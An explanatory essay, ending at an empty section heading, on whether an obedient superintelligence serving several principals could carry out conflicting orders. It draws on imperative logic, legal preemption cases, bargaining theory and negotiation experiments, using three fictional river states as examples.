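# Whether an obedient superintelligence could satisfy all of its principals at once

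## What is the claim, and what counts as a conflict?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. Most writing on the safety of such systems is about whether they would obey people. A separate question is whether an obedient superintelligence could satisfy all the people, companies or states that jointly command it when their orders seem to clash. On one view, such a capable system could nearly always find or create an outcome that satisfies everyone. On the other, conflicts over rank, territory, power and values would remain however capable the system became.

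Researchers call the people, groups or states whose orders an AI system obeys its principals, a term from the economics of delegation. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) opens with two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each may prefer to get its own. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) treats the general case, in which the principals may be individuals, companies or states. One reason to share a system, given by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that if a safe one is as hard to build as it looks, whose values a superintelligence serves matters far less than whether it serves anyone's. Full obedience is an assumption, but the forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* also forecasts it, saying that developers who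 learn to control what an AI system aims at will probably use that skill to build one that follows human orders.

No obedient superintelligence exists, so the arguments on both sides are theoretical, and the evidence comes from human disputes and much weaker AI. Present-day AI agents face a smaller version of the problem. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the developer, deploying organisation, operator and end user may all have a claim on one agent's behaviour, and deciding whose interests come first is partly a governance choice.

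Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave 26 language models requests from several simulated office workers at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol carried out instructions with 94.2% accuracy when the requests agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. That drop is only loosely relevant to a shared superintelligence, because a model passed the conflict test largely by obeying the senior person and refusing the junior one. A scheduling test is more relevant, since models had to find a meeting time that suited every required attendee. The best model, GLM-5.3, did so in 80.1% of cases. Weaker models often failed through procedural mistakes. Llama-3-70B, for instance, tended to fix a time before it had asked everyone when they were free. A more capable system would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but that is little evidence of how it would handle disputes where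 no suitable time exists.

### What more capability could do

The optimistic view rests on three things a superintelligence could do when orders conflict. It could find an option nobody had thought of, correct a mistaken belief that led a principal to give an order, or produce more of whatever the principals were short of.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects even near-term systems to make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit all sides. On mistaken beliefs, its *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that much apparent moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legal euthanasia, for example, only because they predict different consequences for society. Drexler (2018) makes the case for producing more in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, arguing that a thousandfold growth in resources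 would leave little worth fighting over. He also comes closest to the optimistic view as a whole, because he thinks greater resources, together with agreements that only strong AI could put into effect, can reconcile many concerns that seem opposed.

Sceptics answer that some orders are about other people. A principal may want a larger share than its rival, a higher rank, a particular piece of land, power over someone, or a say in how a neighbour lives. More factories do not obviously help with these, because part of the order is that somebody else go without or give way. Drexler grants some of this in his later essay of the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, where he says that vast wealth softens rivalry over status only "to some degree" and that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

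More capability might even increase disagreement among principals. Forethought compares two theories of a good life, one that counts pleasure and one that counts satisfied preferences. While people have little power to improve lives, supporters of both theories want much the same things, such as better health. If they could pursue either theory to its limit, they would want very different worlds, and the pleasure theorist's ideal might be an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. The example is speculative, but it casts doubt on the assumption that disagreements shrink as ability grows. Forethought still thinks that, under the right conditions, some trade or compromise between moral views is the most likely way to reach a very good future.

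### Orders, outcomes and the feasible set

Both views are vague without an account of what counts as carrying out an order. An order can be treated as the set of all outcomes that would fulfill it. "Keep my country safe from invasion" is a large set because countless arrangements would fulfill it, while "Station my troops on that ridge by Friday" is a much smaller one. The feasible set contains every outcome that the superintelligence could bring about with its present knowledge and resources.

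Write A, B and C for the orders of three principals and F for the feasible set. The outcomes that satisfy everyone are those that belong to A, B and C together, which mathematicians write as A ∩ B ∩ C. The servant can obey all three exactly when at least one of those outcomes also lies in F:

A ∩ B ∩ C ∩ F ≠ ∅

where ∅ stands for the empty set. Finding options, in these terms, is a search inside F for an outcome that already satisfies everyone. Producing more enlarges F. Correcting beliefs changes A, B or C, because a principal who learns that the ridge has no military value may withdraw the order or replace it with a broader one.

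Whether all the principals can be satisfied therefore depends a good deal on how broad their orders are. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats human values as the overlap of everyone's specific preferences and concludes that the overlap is "effectively empty". That is plausible for billions of people and every detail they care about, but it does not follow that three principals with a handful of orders each have no overlap. Reading the orders loosely enough can remove almost any conflict, for example by taking "give me the ridge" to mean "make me feel secure". A fully obedient servant may suggest a broader order like this but cannot substitute it, because the principal decides what counts as carrying out the order.

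### Four kinds of conflict

Three fictional states jointly command a superintelligence. They lie along one river, with Arvane upstream, Belmere in the middle and Corland at the mouth.

Sometimes the feasible set contains an outcome that satisfies everyone, but nobody has noticed it. Arvane orders the superintelligence to provide enough water for its crops all summer, Belmere orders it to keep the river deep enough for barges, and Corland orders it to make sure the spring flood keeps feeding its fisheries. Every plan the three governments have drawn up includes a dam that would make one of these orders impossible to fulfill. The superintelligence finds that porous rock under Arvane's plain could store the river's winter surplus, which farmers could pump up in summer instead of drawing from the river.

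In a resource conflict, the principals could all have what they ordered if there were more of something, but not by rearranging what there is now. Suppose each of the three states orders 60 gigawatts of electricity for its industry, 180 in all, and their grids together can supply 150. With another 30 gigawatts of capacity, the servant could carry out every order. But if the states want the power this winter and new stations take three years to build, it can't carry out every order in time.

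Physical law can make a joint outcome permanently impossible. Arvane orders that the computer running the three states' common stock exchange be located in its capital. Corland orders that traders in its own capital, 1,500 kilometres away, get replies from that computer within 5 milliseconds of asking. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel that distance, so a request and its reply take at least 10. The two orders do not contradict each other, since both could be satisfied if signals could travel faster than light. But unless present physics is wrong about that limit, no amount of money or new discovery will make it possible to satisfy both.

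Logical incompatibility is stricter still. Arvane orders that it have more warships than either neighbour, and Belmere orders the same for itself. Any outcome that carries out Arvane's order fails Belmere's, so A ∩ B is empty whatever the feasible set contains. Building each state a thousand more ships would not resolve the conflict, though people can easily mistake it for a shortage because both states seem to be asking for ships. (Economists call a good positional when its value to the owner depends on having more of it than others have.) One order has to be dropped or changed, and engineering skill does not determine which.

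Greater capability can thus resolve a conflict that exists because of a shortage or because nobody has found the solution, but a conflict that comes from physics or logic ends only if somebody changes an order. Optimists and sceptics disagree largely about how many real conflicts are of each kind, which is often unclear from the wording of the orders. Arvane may want the largest navy only because it fears invasion. If so, it might gladly accept a reliable coastal defence instead, and the contradiction with Belmere would disappear. If Arvane wants to be first for its own sake, no defence will be an acceptable substitute, and the contradiction will remain.

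### Pareto improvements and zero-sum situations

So far we have treated an order as something the servant either carries out or does not. Principals usually also care how much they get, and economists represent this with payoffs, which are numbers for how well an outcome suits each party. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. The table adds a fourth outcome to their three, in which a quarrel ruins the cake.

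| Outcome | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| A quarrel ruins the cake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off by its own judgment and none worse off. Moving from the ruined cake to any other row is a Pareto improvement, even if the move is to "all to Alice", because Bob would have had no cake anyway. No move among the first three rows is a Pareto improvement, because giving Alice or Bob more leaves the other with less. Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal when no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. A Pareto-optimal policy need not be fair, since giving Alice everything is Pareto-optimal, as is an even split.

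A situation is zero-sum when any gain to one party is an equal loss to the others. The division of the cake is zero-sum when measured in cake, because Bob loses every slice that Alice gains. The payoffs are not zero-sum, because if Alice gets the whole cake instead of half, her payoff rises by 10 and Bob's falls by 20. Their interests in the division are still opposed, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes the same point about fixed resources in general. So showing that a dispute is not zero-sum does not prove that both sides can have what they want.

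### Opposed interests and open conflict

Two parties can want opposite things and still prefer a deal to a fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) argued that even enemies at war have some interests in common, unless the war is fought to exterminate the other side. He saw most conflicts as bargaining situations, in which each side's success depends on what the other chooses and both have reason to avoid mutual damage. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled that even John Strachey, a former British defence minister, admitted he had not understood that a conflict could be inherently non-zero-sum until he read the book.

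The political scientist Fearon (1995) illustrates the idea with numbers in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states bargain over $100. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each state more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, let p be the probability that state A would win, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to A and B, measured as fractions of the prize. Both states do better than they would by fighting under any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This result requires that neither state is risk-seeking, that the prize can be divided finely, and that there is some true probability of victory for the states to reason about.

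Fearon gives most weight to two reasons why states still fight. The first is that leaders have private knowledge of their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. The second, which he calls a commitment problem, is that some deals fail because one side could later gain by breaking them. He accepts that a prize that can't be divided might also cause a war, but finds this less convincing, since states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain.

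If the two states each ordered a superintelligence to secure the whole $100 and it led them to split the money evenly, it would spare them a war but disobey them both. Each state would be $20 better off than it expected to be by fighting, but would still want the other's $50. "Satisfying all of its principals" can mean carrying out every order, or only producing a result that every principal prefers to a fight or to the status quo. The second is much easier to achieve. Drexler argues for satisfaction in this weaker sense, with futures that more or less everyone would prefer. A world could meet his standard while several of its principals still wanted what the others had.

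## Which orders can no servant carry out together?

Arvane and Belmere share an archive of old secret-police files. Arvane orders the superintelligence to open the archive to the public, and Belmere orders it to keep the archive closed. If both orders cover the same files over the same period, they are logically incompatible, and no servant could carry out both, however capable.

Orders that use words such as "only", "sole" or "never" often contradict each other. If Arvane and Belmere each order that only their own flag fly over the customs house, or that they be the sole supplier of grain to the same city, the servant can't obey both. Nor can it obey both Belmere's order that the three states' power grids never be connected and Corland's order that they be connected by 2030. Two orders to have "more than anyone else" also conflict, as they did with the warships, and even a tie disobeys both.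 The same problem arises when two principals each order that they have sole sovereignty over a holy place or exclusive command of the superintelligence itself.

These words suggest a conflict but don't guarantee one. "Only Arvane's flag over the north gate" is compatible with "only Belmere's flag over the south gate", while the two orders about the archive contradict each other without using any of the words. Other orders only seem to conflict. Suppose Arvane and Belmere each say "give me a palace on this hill". Neither order mentions the other's palace, so a servant could carry out both by building two. If the hill is too small, a capable servant might terrace it or build it up. But if each government asks for the only palace on the hill, no servant can carry out both orders, however large the hill is.

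### A test for orders with conditions

Vranas (2008) refines this test in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* by treating a command as a pair of sets, the outcomes that satisfy it and the outcomes that violate it. Every outcome either satisfies or violates a plain command such as "close the gates". But if the command is "If the river floods, close the gates" and the river doesn't flood, the servant neither satisfies nor violates it. Vranas calls the command "avoided" in that case.

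Asking whether one outcome could satisfy every order can give the wrong answer when the orders are conditional. Suppose Arvane orders "if the river floods, close the gates" and Belmere orders "if it doesn't flood, leave them open". No outcome satisfies both, because the river cannot both flood and not flood, yet the servant can easily do as it was told. Vranas therefore counts a set of orders as inconsistent only if every possible outcome violates at least one of them. For orders without conditions, this test gives the same answer as asking whether one outcome could satisfy them all.

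Vranas illustrates a surprising consequence of the test with an exam. A student must answer three of five questions. If she answers both questions 1 and 2, she must also answer question 3, and if she answers both questions 1 and 2, she must not answer question 3. The student might complain that these instructions are contradictory, but Vranas thinks the instructor can rightly reply that she should not answer both 1 and 2.

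A more capable servant may be able to avoid conflicts like this by preventing the condition that triggers them. A student can choose which questions to answer, but as Vranas points out, nobody can normally prevent rain, so orders that clash only when it rains may leave an agent with no way to obey them all. Suppose Arvane wants the gates closed if the river floods and Belmere wants them open. A servant that cannot control the river will have to disobey one of them when it floods. A superintelligence that could build enough reservoirs upstream might prevent floods, and then neither order would apply. This works only where the clash depends on a condition the servant can prevent, and the archive orders have no such condition.

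Some philosophers doubt that commands have a logic at all. *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* argues that the idea rests on a mistaken parallel between commands and statements. But the paper accepts that we can reason in ordinary statements about what given commands require, so its objection matters little here.

Contradictory orders are harder to deal with when they come from different principals. Vranas discusses an example from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, in which a private receives orders from two sergeants. If one sergeant tells him both to leave the room and not to leave it, he can dismiss this as nonsense. If one tells him to leave and the other tells him to stay, each order makes sense on its own, and he has to choose. Vranas replies that the orders are equally inconsistent in both cases, and that the cases differ in what the private has reason to do. A superintelligence with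 several principals is in the second situation. Neither Arvane nor Belmere has said anything confused, so pointing out the contradiction gives neither of them a reason to back down.

### Orders that clash only in threes

Checking orders two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose the three states are considering a canal beside the river. Arvane, worried about losing water, orders that no canal be built without a lock. Belmere orders the servant to dig the canal. Corland, whose fish migrate upstream, orders that no lock be built.

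| Outcome | Arvane: no canal without a lock | Belmere: dig the canal | Corland: no lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal with a lock | Carried out | Carried out | Disobeyed |
| Canal without a lock | Disobeyed | Carried out | Carried out |
| Lock but no canal | Carried out | Disobeyed | Disobeyed |
| No canal and no lock | Carried out | Disobeyed | Carried out |

Any two of the three governments can find a row in which both get what they ordered, but no row satisfies all three. If each government gave ten orders, there would be 435 pairs to check, and even if the orders in every pair were compatible, all thirty might still be impossible to carry out together.

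Events can also turn compatible orders into incompatible ones. *Conflicting Imperatives and Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Hansen 2004) examines commands that an agent could have fulfilled together until unlucky circumstances made that impossible. If Belmere dropped its order, the servant could satisfy Arvane and Corland by building nothing. But if a landslide then cut a channel where the canal would have gone, there would be a canal without a lock, and a weak servant would have to disobey one of the two governments. A strong servant could fill in the channel. Capability can end this conflict because it comes from circumstances, but it cannot end the conflict among the original three orders.

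A servant that finds a real contradiction in its orders still has to do something, but the standard logic of obligation is no help. In that logic, a duty to do something and a duty not to do it together imply a duty to do anything, a problem Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus call "deontic explosion". A servant that reasoned this way could conclude from the archive orders that it must sink Corland's fishing fleet. One repair, which van der Torre and Tan attribute to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is to combine two duties into one only when they are consistent with each other.

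That prevents absurd conclusions but leaves open which order to obey. Hansen writes in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* that an agent whose instructions conflict can at best be expected to follow a maximal subset of them, meaning a set to which it could add no further instruction without creating a conflict. The canal dispute has three such sets, and each leaves out a different government. Hansen notes that ranking the instructions can help to choose between sets, though logicians have found it difficult to say exactly how. A shared superintelligence would also need someone to supply the ranking, and Arvane, Belmere and Corland would presumably disagree about who that should be.

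### Obeying both rules by doing nothing

Lawyers disagree about what counts as a conflict between two rules. Wilfred Jenks, in *The Conflict of Law-Making Treaties* (1953), defined a conflict in the strict sense as a case in which a state bound by two treaties cannot comply with both. Others prefer a broader definition that includes cases where one rule defeats the point of another. Joost Pauwelyn, in *Conflict of Norms in Public International Law* (2003), defends a broad definition under which a treaty that permits something can conflict with one that forbids it. Suppose one treaty allows a state to tax foreign ships and another prohibits the tax. The state can comply with both by never imposing the tax, so the treaties do not conflict in the strict sense, but the permission becomes worthless.

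In the United States, a state law has no effect if it conflicts with federal law. Under the narrow test in *Florida Lime and Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), one kind of conflict exists where complying with both laws is "a physical impossibility". In the decision's hypothetical example, federal rules banned the marketing of avocados with more than 7% oil and California excluded avocados with less than 8%, so no avocado could meet both requirements. A grower could still obey both rules by selling no avocados in California, because the rules are conditional in Vranas's terms and a grower who stays out of the market violates neither.

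The main issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013) was whether such an escape counts as compliance. Karen Bartlett had taken sulindac, a generic painkiller, and suffered a rare reaction that destroyed or opened wounds on more than 60% of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her over $21 million. The majority read New Hampshire law as requiring the manufacturer to make the drug safer by changing its composition or strengthening its warnings. Federal law forbade makers of generic drugs to do either on their own, and sulindac could not be redesigned anyway because it is a single molecule.

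The appeals court had thought that the company could obey both laws by not making the drug. Five of the nine justices rejected this. They held that under the Supreme Court's precedents, someone trying to satisfy both laws need not "cease acting altogether". In every earlier case where the Court had found compliance impossible, they noted, the company or person could have avoided the conflict by quitting. If quitting counted as a way to comply, the test for impossibility would be "all but meaningless".

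Justice Breyer replied in dissent that compliance was not literally impossible, because the manufacturer could leave New Hampshire or pay damages. Justice Sotomayor, in a separate dissent, denied that the state had ordered a change of label. On her reading, it had let the manufacturer choose whether to make the drug safer, withdraw it, or compensate the people it injured. So the justices disagreed about both what the law required and what would count as obeying it.

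The case is an imperfect guide to a shared superintelligence. The Supreme Court was deciding whether a state law had to yield to federal law, which the US Constitution already ranked higher. Joint principals may have no such ranking. The drug company also had its own reasons to keep selling, which a fully obedient servant would not have. But the servant's principals do have interests, and a way of avoiding the conflict that is acceptable to the servant may be useless to them.

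Suppose a toll bridge connects Arvane and Belmere. Arvane orders that every lorry crossing the bridge pay only in Arvane's currency, and Belmere orders that every lorry pay only in Belmere's. The servant closes the bridge. No lorry crosses, so the servant has violated neither order. Both governments are furious because they wanted trade and toll revenue. An outcome can fit the wording of every order even though every principal rejects it.

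Preventing the flood in the earlier example has the same logical form as closing the bridge, but it was a much better escape because both governments would be glad to have no floods, and neither wants an empty bridge. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence could nearly always carry out every order therefore has to say whether closing the bridge would count. If it would, the claim is easier to defend but less interesting. A more capable servant would also be better at finding such escapes, since it could prevent more of the situations in which its orders apply.

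### Reading orders for their purpose

One natural remedy is for the servant to consider what each order is for. Perhaps Arvane wants the archive open so that historians can learn how the secret police worked, and Belmere wants it closed to protect people who informed on their neighbours. The superintelligence could publish the files with names and other identifying details removed. The original orders would still contradict each other, but both governments might happily accept the result. Human negotiators often make progress by asking what a demand is meant to achieve.

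Sometimes the servant only has to work out what a principal meant. Vranas observes that "open that window" can express a command to open it now or a command to open it sooner or later. If Arvane is content for the archive to open eventually, and Belmere wants it closed only until the last informer has died, the two governments never gave contradictory orders. Finding this out is part of obeying them, and a superintelligence would probably be much better at it than a human official.

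But the purposes themselves may contradict each other. Arvane may want the archive open so that everyone learns who the informers were, while Belmere wants nobody ever to find out. No redaction will satisfy both. One could look for deeper purposes. Perhaps Arvane wants justice and Belmere wants social peace, which need not conflict. But if Arvane regards public exposure as an essential part of justice, the contradiction returns. If one keeps looking for deeper purposes, they eventually become so general ("a good future for our people") that almost any outcome could be said to serve them, including many that the government would hate.

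Two orders can be compatible as worded but conflict in purpose. If Belmere orders a new seaport and Corland orders an expansion of its existing one, the servant can build both. But if Belmere wants its port to take over all of Corland's shipping and Corland wants to keep that shipping, the servant cannot give both governments what they want.

Sotomayor's dissent illustrates how much can depend on purpose. US courts can also strike down a state law because it obstructs the purpose of a federal law, even where complying with both is possible. Sotomayor thought this was the better way to approach Bartlett's case. It would have led the justices to ask whether Congress meant federal drug approval to set a maximum safety standard or only a minimum. New Hampshire's stricter rule would undermine a maximum but could supplement a minimum. She also acknowledged that courts can abuse this approach by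 defining the federal purpose too broadly.

A servant that reinterprets its orders faces the same danger, as an old puzzle about commands shows. If someone orders you to post a letter and you do, you have also done what the command "post the letter or burn it" requires, so the second command seems to follow from the first. Yet, as Hansen points out, anyone who accepts that inference must accept that burning the letter satisfies a command derived from the original. Any outcome that satisfies an order also satisfies countless broader ones, some of which allow things the principal would never accept. The servant cannot work out by logic alone which broader order is a reasonable substitute. It needs to know what the principal would accept, and the most reliable way to learn that is to ask.

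A superintelligence could try to predict what its principals would say instead of asking them. With one principal this might work well, and a good assistant does something similar when correcting an obvious slip. With several principals, the servant has a reason to prefer whichever reading of an order removes the conflict, even if the principal didn't mean it that way. Reinterpretation can also favour one side. If the servant publishes the redacted files without asking, Belmere loses little, while Arvane, which ordered an open archive, gets a heavily redacted one. If Arvane agrees to the redactions, it has changed its order and the conflict is over. If it does not agree, the servant has disobeyed it, however sensible the compromise may look to everyone else. Arvane could then order the servant to publish every file unredacted and not to substitute anything it thinks Arvane would like better.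 A fully obedient servant would have to publish the files or tell Arvane that it cannot do so without disobeying Belmere.

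## How many disputes would a better search for options settle?

A dispute can go on even though a solution exists that everyone involved would welcome. The standard example comes from *Constructive Conflict*, in which Follett (1925), an American writer on management, recalls sharing a small room of the Harvard Library with another reader who wanted the window open, while she wanted it shut. Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off herself, and the other reader wanted more air but did not care which window it came through, so they opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting.

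Follett called this integration and contrasted it with the more familiar methods of domination, where one side wins, and compromise, where each side gives up part of what it wants. She expected conflicts settled by compromise to come back in some other form because neither side would stay content. Opening the window halfway would have been a compromise, with some draught for her and less air for the other reader. Researchers now call the search for solutions that serve both sides integrative bargaining. In distributive bargaining, each side tries to get a larger share of something fixed. The window story reached a wide audience through the negotiation guide *Getting to Yes* (1981). Its acknowledgements thank Follett for a tale of "two men quarrelling in a library", as Kluwer Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021) points out.

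A superintelligence that took the two readers literally could not have satisfied both, since "open this window" and "keep this window shut" are logically incompatible. The solution obeyed Follett's request and disobeyed the other reader's, but the other reader didn't mind. In the river dispute between Arvane, Belmere and Corland, by contrast, storing the winter surplus in porous rock carried out all three governments' orders exactly as given. A better search could settle either kind of dispute, but in the library someone also had to accept a substitute for their original request.

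### Trading across issues

When no outcome gives every party everything it wants, the parties may still do much better by trading. Suppose Arvane and Belmere share a dam and a toll bridge. Each wants to decide when the dam releases water and to keep the toll revenue. Arvane has farms to irrigate and cares mostly about the water, while Belmere is short of money and cares mostly about the tolls. In the table, a government that gets its way on both issues scores 100 points.

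| Settlement | Arvane's points | Belmere's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Arvane controls the water, Belmere takes the tolls | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Belmere controls the water, Arvane takes the tolls | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Arvane gets both | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Belmere gets both | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Splitting each issue evenly leaves both governments 30 points worse off than the trade in the second row. The trade works only because they rank the issues differently. If both valued the water at 80 and the tolls at 20, their scores would add up to 100 under every settlement, and the dispute would be zero-sum.

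*To Err Is Human* (Drake, 1995) describes an early experiment by Pruitt and Lewis on this kind of trade. A buyer and a seller had to agree on prices for iron, sulphur and coal, with nine possible prices for each. Iron offered more profit to the buyer and coal more to the seller, so a pair did best when the seller gave way on iron and the buyer gave way on coal. A computer given both sides' profits could compare all 729 possible deals at once.

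For the same reason, *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) treats the complexity of business negotiations as an asset. Two people haggling over the price of a necklace have no other issue to trade against it, but companies can also bargain over delivery, service, financing and timing. A superintelligence could search much more widely, through everything the three states do, for something that Belmere values highly and Arvane could give up with little loss.

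Bazerman also describes a procedure recommended by the negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa, in which parties who have reached a deal hire someone to look for a better one. Either party may veto the new proposal and keep the original agreement. A shared superintelligence could do this continually for its principals, and any principal could reject a change that it thought would make it worse off.

If each government had ordered the servant to secure both the water and the tolls, the servant would disobey both governments by making the trade, just as it would by splitting Fearon's $100 evenly. The trade also doesn't meet Follett's own definition of integration, under which neither side sacrifices anything, although later researchers call this kind of trade "integrative".

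### How often people miss a better deal

If human negotiators nearly always found the good trades, a superintelligence would have little to add. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of what negotiators believe about each other and how those beliefs affect their deals. Drake describes a design in which 180 people negotiated the sale of a car. Buyer and seller had to agree on the financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate, with five options for each. Two of these issues mattered more to one side and two to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions.

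Thompson and Hastie asked the negotiators to estimate each other's payoffs at the start, after five minutes and at the end. Nearly everyone began by assuming that the other side's interests were exactly opposed to their own. A seller whose payoffs ran from $0 to $4,000 across the financing options would guess that the buyer's ran from $4,000 to $0 across the same options. Researchers call this the fixed-pie or fixed-sum error. People who made it fought for the best result on every issue and earned less than they could have. In their companion chapter, in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie report the same assumption in answers on rating scales and in what people said when they thought aloud.

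Many negotiators corrected the error as they talked, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. This limits what the experiments can show about superintelligence. If a few minutes of conversation can reveal a trade, a competent human mediator could presumably find it too.

More surprisingly, two sides can fail to agree on something they both want. Bazerman gives the example of a company that wants to train its staff to do more kinds of work, while the staff want training to make their jobs more secure. Each side may assume the other is opposed and settle for less training than both would like. In a simulated negotiation over eight issues, Leigh Thompson included two on which both parties had identical preferences. About 39% of pairs missed the outcome they both preferred on at least one of these. Even when pairs did agree on that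 outcome, they often thought they had beaten the other side.

Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on this mistake. They found that it was pervasive, and that people sometimes settled for the worse outcome even after realising their interests were compatible. A better search would not help those people, since they already knew about the better option.

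The experiments suggest that negotiators miss so many good deals because they share too little information about what they want. According to Drake, Thompson found in a 1991 review that negotiators spent less than 10% of their bargaining time exchanging such information. Telling them that the other side's priorities might differ from their own did not make them share more. Yet joint results improved significantly even when only one negotiator gave or asked for this information. People may keep quiet because they fear that the other side will take advantage of what they reveal, or because they assume there is nothing useful to learn.

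Arvane and Belmere could each tell a shared superintelligence privately how much they cared about the water and the tolls, and it could propose the trade without passing on either government's figures. Each government could still infer something about the other's priorities from the proposal, but perhaps less than it would from an open negotiation.

It might also matter that the proposal came from neither government. In a 1990 study by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, which Bazerman describes, people judged how an arms-reduction proposal would affect the United States and the Soviet Union. Of those told that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union. When the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan, only 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union at all, and 45% thought both countries would benefit equally. People who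 distrust a rival's idea might accept the same idea from a superintelligence that served both sides, unless they suspected it was secretly working for the rival.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers designed these negotiations to include a good trade or an outcome that both sides preferred. The experiments therefore measure how often people miss such a solution when there is one, not how many real disputes have one. Bazerman thinks that only a small percentage of negotiations are purely about dividing a fixed resource. But he is writing mainly about business, and his examples of these exceptions include athletic competitions and some corporate promotions. Such cases may be more common in disputes between states.

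Drake also points out that earlier studies of the fixed-pie error had used only American or other Western participants. Her own study of international negotiation found that cultural orientation affected such errors, but no more strongly than other features of the negotiation did. In *Team negotiation*, Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team, because teams exchanged more information and discovered more trades. Teams of friends did worse at this than teams of people who were not friends. Ordinary changes in how people negotiate can therefore recover some of the gains they miss, but the experiments don't show how much more a far better search would find.

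### What a larger search can do

A simple model illustrates roughly how much a larger search could help, though real preferences would not follow it exactly. Suppose the superintelligence picks m options at random from a very large pool, and each of n principals has ranked the whole pool from best to worst. Suppose also that the rankings are independent, so that knowing an option's place in Arvane's ranking would not help predict its place in Belmere's.

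The chance that a given option falls in the top fraction q of one principal's ranking is q. The chance that it does so for all n principals is qⁿ, that is, q multiplied by itself n times. It therefore fails for at least one principal with probability 1 − qⁿ, and all m options fail with probability (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ. The chance that at least one option is in everyone's top fraction is what remains:

1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ

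With two principals and the top 1%, qⁿ is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. About 30,000 options then give a 95% chance that at least one is in the top 1% for both. The number of options needed rises quickly with the number of principals. The middle column of the table shows how many options are needed for a 95% chance that at least one is in everyone's top 10%. The last column fixes the search at 30,000 options and shows the best result that the principals have a 95% chance of getting.

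| Principals | Options needed for everyone's top 10% | Result with 30,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | Top 1% for everyone |
| 3 | 3,000 | Top 5% for everyone |
| 5 | 300,000 | Top 16% for everyone |
| 10 | 30 billion | Top 40% for everyone |

If the aim is to find an option in every principal's top 10%, each new principal multiplies the number of options to search by ten. A superintelligence that could examine a million times as many options could therefore serve only six more principals to the same standard.

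There may well be thirty billion options to choose from, since a negotiation over 15 issues with five possible settlements each has more than 30 billion possible packages. But most of them would be small variations on one another. If Corland hates any plan that includes a dam, a billion plans with slightly different dams are not much better than one. The servant would also have to predict how ten governments would rank the packages, since it could not ask them about each.

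Experiments with people give more encouraging results for larger groups than the model does. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Research*, Laurie Weingart, a professor of organisational behaviour there, explains that groups of more than two negotiators found effective agreements just as well as pairs did. She and her co-researchers think that having several parties breaks the fixed-pie assumption and makes people more cooperative. The model leaves out such effects because it covers only whether the pool contains a good option, not whether people behave in a way that lets them find it. Even in a group that cooperates well, there may be no option that suits every member.

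### When the principals want opposite things

The result depends heavily on the rankings being independent. If Arvane and Belmere rank the options in exactly opposite order, an option in Arvane's top 40% is in Belmere's bottom 40%. No option can be above the middle for both, however many the servant examines.

Most disputes probably lie somewhere between independence and exact opposition. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 to −1 for perfect opposition. Suppose each principal scores every option, and the two sets of scores together follow a standard bell curve. The servant again wants a 95% chance of finding an option in the top 1% for both. It needs about 2,300 options if the correlation is 0.5, the 30,000 from before if it is 0, and about 20 million if it is −0.5, while at −1 no number is enough.

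These figures support the optimists up to a point. Two governments that disagree about most things might still both consider some option excellent, and it could be so rare that no human negotiator would ever find it. An obedient superintelligence able to examine 20 million plans would find it easily. But extra search helps less and less as the two sides' rankings of the options approach exact opposites, as they already are in a dispute over how to divide a fixed sum.

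Adding a third principal does not remove that problem. Three principals can't all have exactly opposite rankings, since if Belmere reverses Arvane's ranking and Corland reverses Belmere's, Corland agrees with Arvane. But if the three are dividing a fixed sum of money and each cares only about its own share, the servant will never find a division that gives each of them more than a third, however long it searches.

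The model also measures how highly a principal ranks an outcome, which doesn't show whether the outcome follows that principal's orders. In a pool of a billion options, one in Arvane's top 1% may still have nearly ten million above it. Arvane might be happy with that option. But if Arvane has ordered the superintelligence to give it the largest navy on the river, a plan that gives it the second largest fails, however well the plan ranks in other respects.

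### Learning what the principals really want

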